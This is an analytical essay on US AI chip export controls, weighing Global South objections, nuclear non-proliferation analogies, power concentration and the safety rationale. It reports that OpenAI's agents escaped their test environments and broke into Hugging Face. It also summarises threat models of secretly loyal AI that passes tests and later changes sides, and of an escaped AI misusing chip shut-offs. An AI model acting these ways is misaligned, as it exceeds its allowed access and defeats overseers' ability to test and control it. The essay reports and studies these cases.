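The UN General Assembly, where poorer countries have the most votes, passed two relevant resolutions in 2024. The United States led the first, on safe AI for sustainable development. China led the second, which called for helping developing countries build AI capacity and for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Both countries supported both resolutions, which passed without a vote. The resolutions are non-binding and cover only non-military AI, so the United States could support them without changing its chip controls, which it defends mainly on military grounds.

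The two powers agreed less about institutions. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against.

A defender of the controls could answer that 193 governments would take years to agree on a threshold, while BIS can change one in weeks. That is a decent argument for acting alone in an emergency, but it gets weaker the longer the emergency lasts, and the US controls are now in their fifth year.

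### Dependence on licensed chips

The second objection is that countries relying on licensed chips cannot have "sovereign AI", meaning systems they can run and adapt without permission from a foreign government or company. Many governments now want such systems. Landymore's *Artificial Inequality* quotes Lacina Koné, head of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments on digital policy, who described the shortage of compute as a matter of "the sovereignty of our digital future".

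*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the fullest objection. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and adapt it on fairly ordinary servers. If rich countries restrict such models and offer nothing in their place, he expects dependence to grow and oversight to weaken, because users would turn to foreign cloud companies, suppliers outside Western rules, or tools that nobody supervises.

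Gomes mainly worries about limits on models, but he thinks chip controls also push activity out of sight. He cites a network that US prosecutors accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under a year.

A country that rents a cheap AI model doesn't gain the ability to train one for its own languages and laws, and its data may still pass through a foreign company. The obvious reply to these critics is that AI is getting cheap enough for everybody, and Gomes concedes that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

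Gomes's evidence also supports defenders of the controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model under severe US restrictions and released it openly, so people in Brazil could download a strong model despite the controls. Gomes also acknowledges that a user can strip the safety training from a model with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Criminals can do this to an open-weight model as easily as a health ministry can.

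Much of the dependence would also exist without licences. A Kenyan laboratory that wants the best chips would still have to buy from Nvidia or rent from a company that did. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereign" products Nvidia, Microsoft and others sell to governments often rearrange dependence on foreign suppliers.

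A licence requirement adds the possibility that a sale will be refused for political reasons. Nvidia normally wants to sell, and a customer can bargain over price. A government that needs Washington's approval has to consider how its trade with China or its vote at the UN might affect its next application. This can matter even if BIS approves nearly every application.

Attracting data centers doesn't solve the problem for host governments. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and find that four are hosted in Vietnam and Vietnamese companies account for one. They add that neither hosting an element nor having a domestic company supply it proves that a government has control.

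### Present harms and development

The third objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing and from what poorer countries need from it. In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that AI made by Western companies suits African problems poorly, weakens local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign infrastructure. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of research on language models, describes a related complaint about "digital colonialism", in which southern countries supply training data to the north and rent computing power from it at high prices. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labeling descriptions of violence and abuse to make OpenAI's systems safer.

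Governments frame the objection in terms of development. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that compute, talent, data and money were scarcest in the Global South.

A year later India hosted the next summit, the first in the Global South. The series had begun at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit, but India named its own the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that emphasized access and economic growth. The declaration took note of a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, but the charter is voluntary and gives no country a right to chips. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

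The objection that worry about catastrophe crowds out development is stronger against AI safety research and its funders than against US chip policy. If it were right, one would expect that worry to dominate the AI summits, but it has lost ground there since 2023. US chip controls kept growing during that time. They rested on military and economic arguments, so persuading US officials to worry less about extinction wouldn't do much to help a Brazilian buyer get chips.

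It also assumes that more compute means development, but people who live near data centers don't always agree. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that opposition from citizens and governments has stalled projects in Latin America.

### Nuclear apartheid

Critics and supporters of chip controls both compare them to the rules on nuclear weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called the US controls the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. Belfield has also proposed a chip agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

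The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, calls for the fullest possible exchange of it, and commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

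India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He objected that the treaty made the weapons of five countries legitimate while forbidding them to everyone else, and that its members had made this division permanent in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely. Critics of safety arguments for chip controls make a similar charge, that a rule justified by a real danger also confirms the position of the countries that developed the technology first.

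The comparison holds in some respects. Both kinds of control depend on scarce physical goods from a few suppliers, and in both cases the countries that write the rules keep what they deny to others.

But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India rejected, at least promised non-nuclear states peaceful access to nuclear technology and eventual disarmament, even if the nuclear powers have kept those promises badly. Countries under US chip controls have signed no such agreement, and nobody has promised them peaceful access or eventual limits on American AI. On this point, the chip controls are harder to defend than the treaty.

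Chips are also harder than nuclear material to sort by use. The fissile form of uranium usually makes up less than 5% of the uranium in reactor fuel and around 90% in weapons material, so inspectors can measure the difference. The same chips can train a model that spots crop disease or one that finds ways into a hospital's network. Denying a poor country chips therefore deprives it of more peaceful benefits than denying it highly enriched uranium does.

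A closer parallel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an arrangement among exporters in which buyers have no vote. Supplier governments set it up after India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This history supports the objection that exporters make rules for everyone else without asking them, but it also supports the exporters' concern that buyers can turn civilian technology into weapons.

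In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at the US government's urging, exempted India from its export rules even though India hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A critic can reasonably conclude that good relations with the United States counted for more than the principle of non-proliferation.

Some critics would accept a fairer version of the nuclear model. Gomes wants chips that can prove how they are being used, overseen by an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He objects to restrictions that offer no such alternative, and would probably tolerate more intrusive hardware than BIS has so far required. That hardware isn't available yet. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

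### Harm from uncontrolled chips

Defenders of the controls reply that poorer countries would also suffer, perhaps the most, if dangerous AI spread freely. In 2022 a ransomware gang disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. That attack didn't require AI, but better hacking tools would make similar attacks easier, and few poor countries can afford strong defenses. An engineered disease would be worse, and rich countries might buy most of the early vaccines, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

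This is a good reason for a government in San José or Nairobi to want limits on dangerous AI, but a weaker reason to accept limits on its own chip purchases. Keeping chips out of Kenya doesn't protect Kenyans from a gang in Russia unless those chips would have reached the gang. Export controls also don't restrain companies in the United States, where most of the compute is and where a dangerous model is therefore more likely to appear.

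### Chips before neutrality

Many governments in the Global South seem to want American chips more than independence from American rules. In February 2026, at a summit it hosted, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a *New York Times* report that an Emirati company agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips. It adds that some African officials were talking with Huawei about adapting data centers to Chinese chips.

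Several Western institutes think buying AI from abroad is the sensible choice. CSET notes that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns governments not to use sovereignty as an excuse for avoiding the best systems. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on and spreads its purchases among suppliers. That advice is practical for software and cloud services but harder to follow for the most advanced chips, because they have so few suppliers.

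The Global South has no single position on chip controls. India has denounced unequal technology regimes and sought exemptions from them. The Emirates can afford chips on almost any scale but need US permission to buy them, while most low-income countries are held back mainly by shortages of electricity, finance and skilled people. China speaks for the Global South at the UN and also sells it an alternative to Nvidia's chips. The BRICS countries avoided these differences in their 2025 statement by keeping it general.

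A government's willingness to sign an agreement also doesn't show that it finds the terms fair. A buyer with no equally good supplier might accept a licence whether or not it was fair. Better evidence would come from countries that chose the American rules even though they could get comparable chips elsewhere, but so far hardly any country has that alternative.

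## Why do some critics fear whoever holds the controls, whatever the country?

Some critics think power over large amounts of compute is dangerous in anyone's hands, whether Washington, Beijing, a UN agency or Microsoft holds it. Several of them work in the United States or Britain, and some want stricter limits on compute than the US government has ever proposed. Many critics in China and the Global South, by contrast, would object less to chip controls if their own governments had a say in them.

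### Warnings from the advocates

Some of the earliest warnings came from people who favored governing AI through compute. Sastry and colleagues wrote that such governance could serve safety but also infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. Before governments set up an international chip registry, the researchers wanted to know how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" might misuse it. Their term "policymakers" included decision-makers at AI companies.

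Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) added in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that controls on compute can "perpetuate existing power structures". Companies might capture their regulators, and officials might have more opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behavior. All three had worked with Sastry on the longer paper, as had several OpenAI employees. Because of OpenAI's involvement, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues told readers in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that it was "healthy" to suspect the longer paper of bias toward AI developers.

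These warnings deserve more weight than the same warnings from an opponent, because they didn't help the authors' case. But they are general, with no example of a government abusing a control on AI chips, and the authors thought safeguards such as judicial review could reduce the risk.

### From safety tool to instrument of control

A government worried about dangerous AI might set up a registry of large chip holdings, then require a licence to train very large models, and finally adopt a remote shut-off for chips whose owners break the rules. Each measure could work as intended and still be used for other purposes.

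The registry would show the government how much compute every company, university and foreign customer had. If developers also had to report how they used it, the regulator would know more about the state of AI than any of the companies it oversaw. Sastry and colleagues expected this information to interest spies, and thought even one employee moving from the regulator to a company could affect competition. A government could also use the information to decide which rival to obstruct.

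Licensing would favor companies that are already large, and more so as computing gets cheaper. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its main reporting threshold for AI models at 10²⁶ operations of training. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting that much compute at no less than $100 million. The assumptions they list imply considerably more. They took an H100 to perform 990 trillion operations a second at best, to run at 30% of that speed in practice, and to cost about $5.60 an hour:

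10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 3,600) × $5.60 ≈ $520 million.

If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, the same training run would cost about $33 million after a decade. If complying with the licence still cost $5 million, that would add 15% to the bill, up from 1% originally, and much smaller companies would be paying it. The government could prevent this by raising the threshold, but the largest companies would have a reason to lobby against that, and the regulator would probably depend on them for technical advice.

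Officials could also use the shut-off against companies at home. A president who wanted an AI company to drop a lawsuit, or its chatbot to stop criticizing the government, could delay renewing the licence that kept the company's chips running. Sastry and colleagues worried that hackers, or even an AI system that had escaped human control, could use the shut-off to disable computing infrastructure.

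Outsiders have already exploited a feature that a government required for a legitimate purpose. US law makes telephone companies give police a way to tap calls. Ball notes that this helped Chinese hackers get into American telecommunications networks, a breach that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2024. He argues that chips able to check what their owners were computing would contain at least a security vulnerability, and at worst a backdoor for government surveillance of all AI computing. The wiretap case is better evidence that outsiders could exploit such a feature than that the government itself would abuse it.

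A later government would inherit the registry, the licences and the shut-off, whatever the first one had promised. This has already happened with US export licensing. The Biden administration built the chip controls mainly to keep advanced chips from China's military. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in return for 15% of the revenue, turning the power to refuse a sale for security reasons into a way to raise money. Critics pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging fees for export licences, but that safeguard didn't prevent the agreement.

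None of these steps is automatic. The United States doesn't require a licence to train a model domestically, and no law requires AI chips to have a shut-off. The location-check proposals now before Congress would exempt chips inside the country. For now, Americans who fear their own government's control over compute are worried mostly about powers it doesn't have, but some of its existing powers already affect foreign buyers.

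### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and a coup fails if enough of those soldiers and officials refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI capable of doing these jobs would remove that check, even in an established democracy.

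Some critics describe three ways that people who control advanced AI could use it to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts, so that military robots would pass every test and then change sides. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, gaining power until nobody could stop them.

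The report is about AI systems more than chips, but chip controls matter most for the third route, exclusive access, which depends on how far behind everyone else is. Someone who held the signing key for other people's chips could create that gap by letting the chips' licences lapse, without building better AI. A control that left one developer far ahead would also make such a plot easier. US export controls alone don't do this, because they leave several American companies competing near the frontier.

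Compute controls could also help prevent a coup. Plotters would need a lot of compute to train a secretly loyal system, and an independent inspector who could see large training runs might notice the attempt. Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties, sharing the most capable ones with several parties, and having governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. All of this is compatible with governing compute, provided the people who might stage the coup don't control the inspector.

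The scenario is speculative. Armies still consist mostly of people, and nobody has attempted a coup of this kind. But it challenges the argument that an American lead is safe because the United States is a democracy, since a large enough lead could help somebody end that democracy.

### The entente debate

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI. The coalition would scale up its AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting its terms than competing.

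Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, replied that month. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, wrote that others privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He named none of them, so this is weak evidence about what its supporters want, but his main argument doesn't depend on their motives. It runs as follows:

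1. If the West races for a decisive lead in AI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will then neglect safety in order to win.
3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.
4. Whoever builds it first will therefore lose control of it, and both sides will lose everything.

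Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser. Anthony Aguirre, his colleague at the institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it to its builders. If they are right, the entente couldn't deliver American dominance for long.

Tegmark would instead have each country allow "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, and ban AGI until its makers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. He thinks the United States and China would do this out of self-interest, as they already regulate drug safety, and could then cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into following. For a Brazilian or Kenyan critic, that would replace one dominant power with two. Tegmark objects much more to the race to build AGI than to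 great powers making rules for everyone else.

Aguirre doesn't oppose controlling chips either. He objects to the strategy's call to scale quickly, and a government could block chip exports without scaling quickly. He wants hard limits on the compute anyone may use to train or run AI, enforced partly by security features in the chips. These limits would need more intrusive hardware than the Chip Security Act requires, but they would also bind American companies.

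Defenders of the entente reply that the race is already under way, and that if democracies held back, an authoritarian government would take the lead. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still regarded blocking chip sales to authoritarian states as "perhaps the most important single action we can take" (Euronews, 2026), but he also listed democracies and AI companies among those who might misuse AI. He proposed that democracies use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. His main worry about autonomous weapons and AI military strategists was that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Davidson and his co-authors have a similar fear.

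That makes Amodei's position more careful than Tegmark's description of it, but it depends on democracies restraining themselves after they have won. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered the same essay, in which Amodei doubted that human institutions were mature enough for such power. Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome. The Decoder notes that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that export controls, transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs "are not enough", although they had seemed like all that was possible.

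A reader who commented on *The Hopium Wars* thought the crux was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than lasting authoritarian rule. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of lasting authoritarian rule by 30. Racing is worth it unless losing control would be more than three times as bad as lasting authoritarian rule. Tegmark would say 10 points is far too low. A critic of concentrated power would question the 30, because a decisive lead might itself produce authoritarian rule, either within the winning country or over the losing ones. If racing therefore lowered the chance of authoritarian rule by only 5 points, it would be a mistake even if the two outcomes were equally bad.

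Tegmark has described the AI safety community as increasingly split, with one camp arguing that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side should therefore build it first. Only that camp's argument directly supports American dominance.

### If nobody controls compute

Five American companies already own most compute, even without a licensing scheme for training models. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had made deals for compute with large American technology companies. Mistral was among these start-ups, though it had presented itself as a European champion. Defenders of controls can fairly object that leaving compute unregulated also concentrates power, because the richest companies buy most of it.

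The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, has made this one of its main concerns. In its 2023 report *Computational Power and AI*, Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West recommended using competition law against concentration in chips and cloud computing. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that claims of imminent AGI make AI's present course seem inevitable, and essential to American prosperity and global dominance. This is much like the charge that safety arguments for chip controls legitimize US dominance, except that the main beneficiaries here are companies. The belief that AGI is close underlies both the companies' promises and many safety warnings.

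The defender is right that power doesn't spread out without controls, but it doesn't follow that controls would spread it. Export controls restrict buyers abroad, not the five American companies. While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China probably goes to one of its largest American customers. Aguirre's limits would constrain those companies directly, and a government could also reserve subsidized compute for universities, small companies or poorer countries. Anyone who defends chip controls as a remedy for corporate power should defend measures like these.

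Companies and governments also hold different kinds of power. A start-up that Microsoft turns away can try Google, but one that a licensing agency turns away has nowhere else to go in that country. But it can take the agency to court, and voters can replace the politicians in charge. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that companies renting out computing power were using their position for political ends, but thought this might change. The worst combination would be a government and a few companies that protected each other, because competition would no longer restrain the companies, and the companies would have no interest in restraining the government.

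### Evidence that would favor each side

The fear of concentrated control would seem more justified if governments began using chip data for purposes unrelated to safety or smuggling, if small developers became less competitive after a licensing rule took effect, or if approvals depended on political favors. The 15% arrangement is some evidence that approvals do depend on political favors. The fear would seem less justified if, for several years, courts blocked improper uses and new companies kept reaching the frontier.

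Tegmark's case against the entente would be stronger if there were signs that developers were becoming less able to control their systems as those systems improved, or were cutting safety work because a rival was close. The best evidence for Amodei's case for it would be a leading developer that used its lead to delay a risky system, along with signs that Chinese developers would keep going if American ones stopped. A lead gives companies no extra time for safety if they use it only to release stronger models sooner.

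Outsiders will find it hard to check whether political favors affect export licences. US law generally keeps applications confidential, so neither critics nor defenders can compare the buyers BIS approved with those it refused.

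## What is the case that the safety rationale is genuine?

US officials have mostly defended chip controls on military and economic grounds, so the safety case has come largely from AI companies, researchers and think tanks. They argue that access to dangerous models should depend on safeguards, and that a lead over China allows more time to make AI safe. They also argue that chips are the only input to AI that an international agreement could count, and that a few developers are easier to coordinate than many. People can hold these views sincerely and still be wrong about the controls, because each argument depends on premises, which can now be checked against several years of experience.

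### Safeguards before access

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find software flaws and chain them into attacks without human help. The company gave it only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on AI competition with China, reports that with this access the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In June the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

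A restricted release protects people only until somebody else builds a comparable model and makes it freely available. Chip controls delay that by limiting rivals' compute, which gives defenders longer to prepare. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So the danger was real, but a developer on the trend line would have reached the same level about seven months later. The restriction therefore probably gave defenders only months of extra time.

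Anthropic also has evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. US government testers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Chinese labs also often release their models' weights, which makes any safeguards easy to remove.

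Chip controls restrict buyers by country, regardless of their safeguards, so a careful lab in Beijing is refused the same chips as a careless one. DeepSeek still built R1-0528 despite the controls. American developers don't always have good safeguards either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misconduct by its agents. The principle that dangerous capabilities should go only to those who can contain them would have excluded OpenAI, one of the largest American developers, that summer.

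### Buying time with a lead

In his early 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called for keeping millions of chips out of China and made a military case for a US lead in AI. He thought that if both countries had powerful AI, China might pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses. The essay doesn't mention AI escaping human control.

The safety version came in his company's 2026 paper. It needs four premises:

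1. When American and Chinese labs are neck and neck, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.
2. A lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would relieve that pressure.
3. Tighter chip controls, together with action against distillation, can produce such a lead.
4. The leaders will use the extra time for safety.

Anthropic argues for the first three and says little about the fourth. In its favorable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and American labs keep releasing models that are far better than the previous ones. But a lead gives researchers more time to make a system safe only if the leader slows down and gives up part of it. The "breathing room" Anthropic describes would let democracies set rules and norms for AI, which is useful but wouldn't by itself provide that time.

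Other supporters of a lead want it mainly for power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) urges democracies to pull ahead because AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, strategic planners think the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will begin a "hundred-year dynasty".

In September 2026 Amodei proposed using the lead to make AI safer. He called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up, along with independent auditors and global cooperation on rules (Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). A few days earlier a researcher had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei's proposal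 is evidence of sincerity, since someone who used safety only as an excuse for beating China would have had little reason to make it. However, a company near the front also loses less from a general slowdown. The proposal also suggests that companies had not been using the lead to slow down, since the chip controls were almost four years old and the leading developers were only beginning to agree that they should.

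OpenAI has since paused training and cancelled a model's release over safety concerns, though at least some of this came after accidents and was not planned.

Parrack calculates what the United States would give up in a planned slowdown. He estimates that it has about nine times as much compute as China. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. An American lab could match that research with half a unit, leaving the United States 8.5 units for everything else, or 17 times what China would have left. He also estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If he is roughly right, the United States already has a large enough lead to slow down. That is a reason to keep the present controls, but it weakens the case for a bigger lead. Parrack adds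 that no lead is secure while China can steal a finished model or distill it.

### How much of the lead comes from the controls

A tenfold advantage in compute should put a developer well ahead of its rivals. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's resources would need about 1.7 years (log 10 ÷ log 4) to reach the leader's current level. *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report (Egan, 2025), cites a slower rate, with the compute needed for a given ability halving every eight months, so catching up would take about 2.2 years.

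The actual lead is much shorter. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in November 2026. Stanford researchers had earlier concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation for the shortfall. Chinese labs can also read published research. CSIS warned that China could pool its chips so that at least one lab kept up. Defenders of controls will conclude that the US should close the loopholes, but critics can answer that even a very large advantage in chips has not produced the lead Anthropic's argument requires.

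The gap in compute itself is easier to see. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which Huawei chips would have filled them, given when each building opened. A larger Chinese site, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, around 11% of Colossus 2's capacity.

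Two data centers aren't enough to establish what caused the gap, but Huawei's production figures help explain it. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. US controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so its chipmakers can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC can. Even if, in 2028, Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China made for it, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

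Chinese companies also have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The United States would therefore probably lead in compute without any controls, but by less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of a strong Nvidia chip. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that three million exported H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If these figures are right, the controls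 account for most of the gap.

US export controls also left a large gap, because they covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers in 2026, more than Huawei will produce all year, and were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post. Amodei had argued that China could hide $1 billion of smuggling but not $10 billion. He may have been right about smuggling, but Chinese companies had no need to hide that they were renting chips abroad. The November 2026 rule addresses this gap, and the forecast for 2027 was made before the rule.

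### Whether controls hasten Chinese chips

Egan, who supports export controls, warns that relying on them too heavily could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund, but its effort to build domestic chips began well before the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* dates that effort to years before the AI boom, and Anthropic points out that Beijing's main industrial programs are also older than the controls.

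The controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, about half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek plans to use them to run models, which is less demanding than training them. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

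Scarcity may also have encouraged Chinese labs to save compute. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan described methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot that sharply reduce the compute and memory a model needs. Astral Codex Ten replies that researchers in both countries were already looking for such savings as hard as they could, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones.

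The essay also argues that selling chips to China wouldn't stop it from developing its own, because Beijing would sacrifice almost anything for self-sufficiency. This is probably true, but sales could still slow the effort by taking customers away from Huawei.

The safety case for the controls depends on when very dangerous AI arrives. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If that is right, a Chinese supply chain that matures in the 2030s would come too late to undermine the controls. If AI takes longer, the controls may have helped create a chip industry that Washington can't restrict and that an agreement among today's suppliers wouldn't cover. Anyone who defends the controls on safety grounds therefore needs to think short timelines are likely enough to justify that risk.

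### The only input anyone can count

Lennart Heim, who worked with Sastry on compute governance, is the best-known advocate of regulating AI through chips, which inspectors can count. If governments ever agree to limit AI, they will need to know who has how much compute, and records of this would be easier to set up while a few companies make nearly all the chips.

Astral Codex Ten clearly puts safety first in its case for tags that report a chip's location and use. The tags would be a key technology for monitoring an international pause, and would "incidentally" make smuggling easier to stop. Congress reverses these priorities. But the same essay insists that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China". Heim also makes both safety and competitive arguments. In a 2025 RAND commentary quoted in *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), he wrote that an advantage in compute "compounds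 into a broader economic advantage over time".

Egan starts from the same premise as Heim and concludes that the United States should lead. Egan's report says Washington should keep frontier training at home and with its closest allies, and supply other partners with less powerful computing. It picks out six countries: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom. It recommends offering partners useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier compute, and privacy technology to ease their worries about sovereignty. It also recommends working through international bodies, partly "to build legitimacy".

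That last phrase nearly describes what critics say safety arguments do for US power, though Egan's case is mostly about national security and the report states its aim openly. The ease of controlling chips is equally useful to a government that wants a treaty and to one that wants to stay ahead.

Chips are also harder to count from outside than the argument suggests. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval for the Horinger site runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can find a data center, but two rivals would need much more precise checks to trust a limit, such as inspections or features in the chips. CSIS expects China to hide large clusters among aluminum smelters and other sites that already use a lot of power. Any limit would also become outdated quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls 64-fold in four years, and the limit would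 have to fall as far to block the same ability.

Counting AI chips, even perfectly, wouldn't require one country to deny them to another. Denying them can make counting harder, because smuggled chips disappear from the records and Huawei has no reason to build American tracking into its own chips. The argument that chips need to be counted supports registering them everywhere, including in the United States, much better than it supports refusing to sell them to China.

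### Fewer developers to coordinate

If dangerous AI takes millions of chips, only a few organizations can build it, and a small group can more easily agree to stop. Suppose a pause holds only if every leading developer respects it, and each has a 95% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With 4 developers, the pause would hold about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Adding the 13 Chinese labs in Anthropic's comparison would lower that to about 42% (0.95¹⁷).

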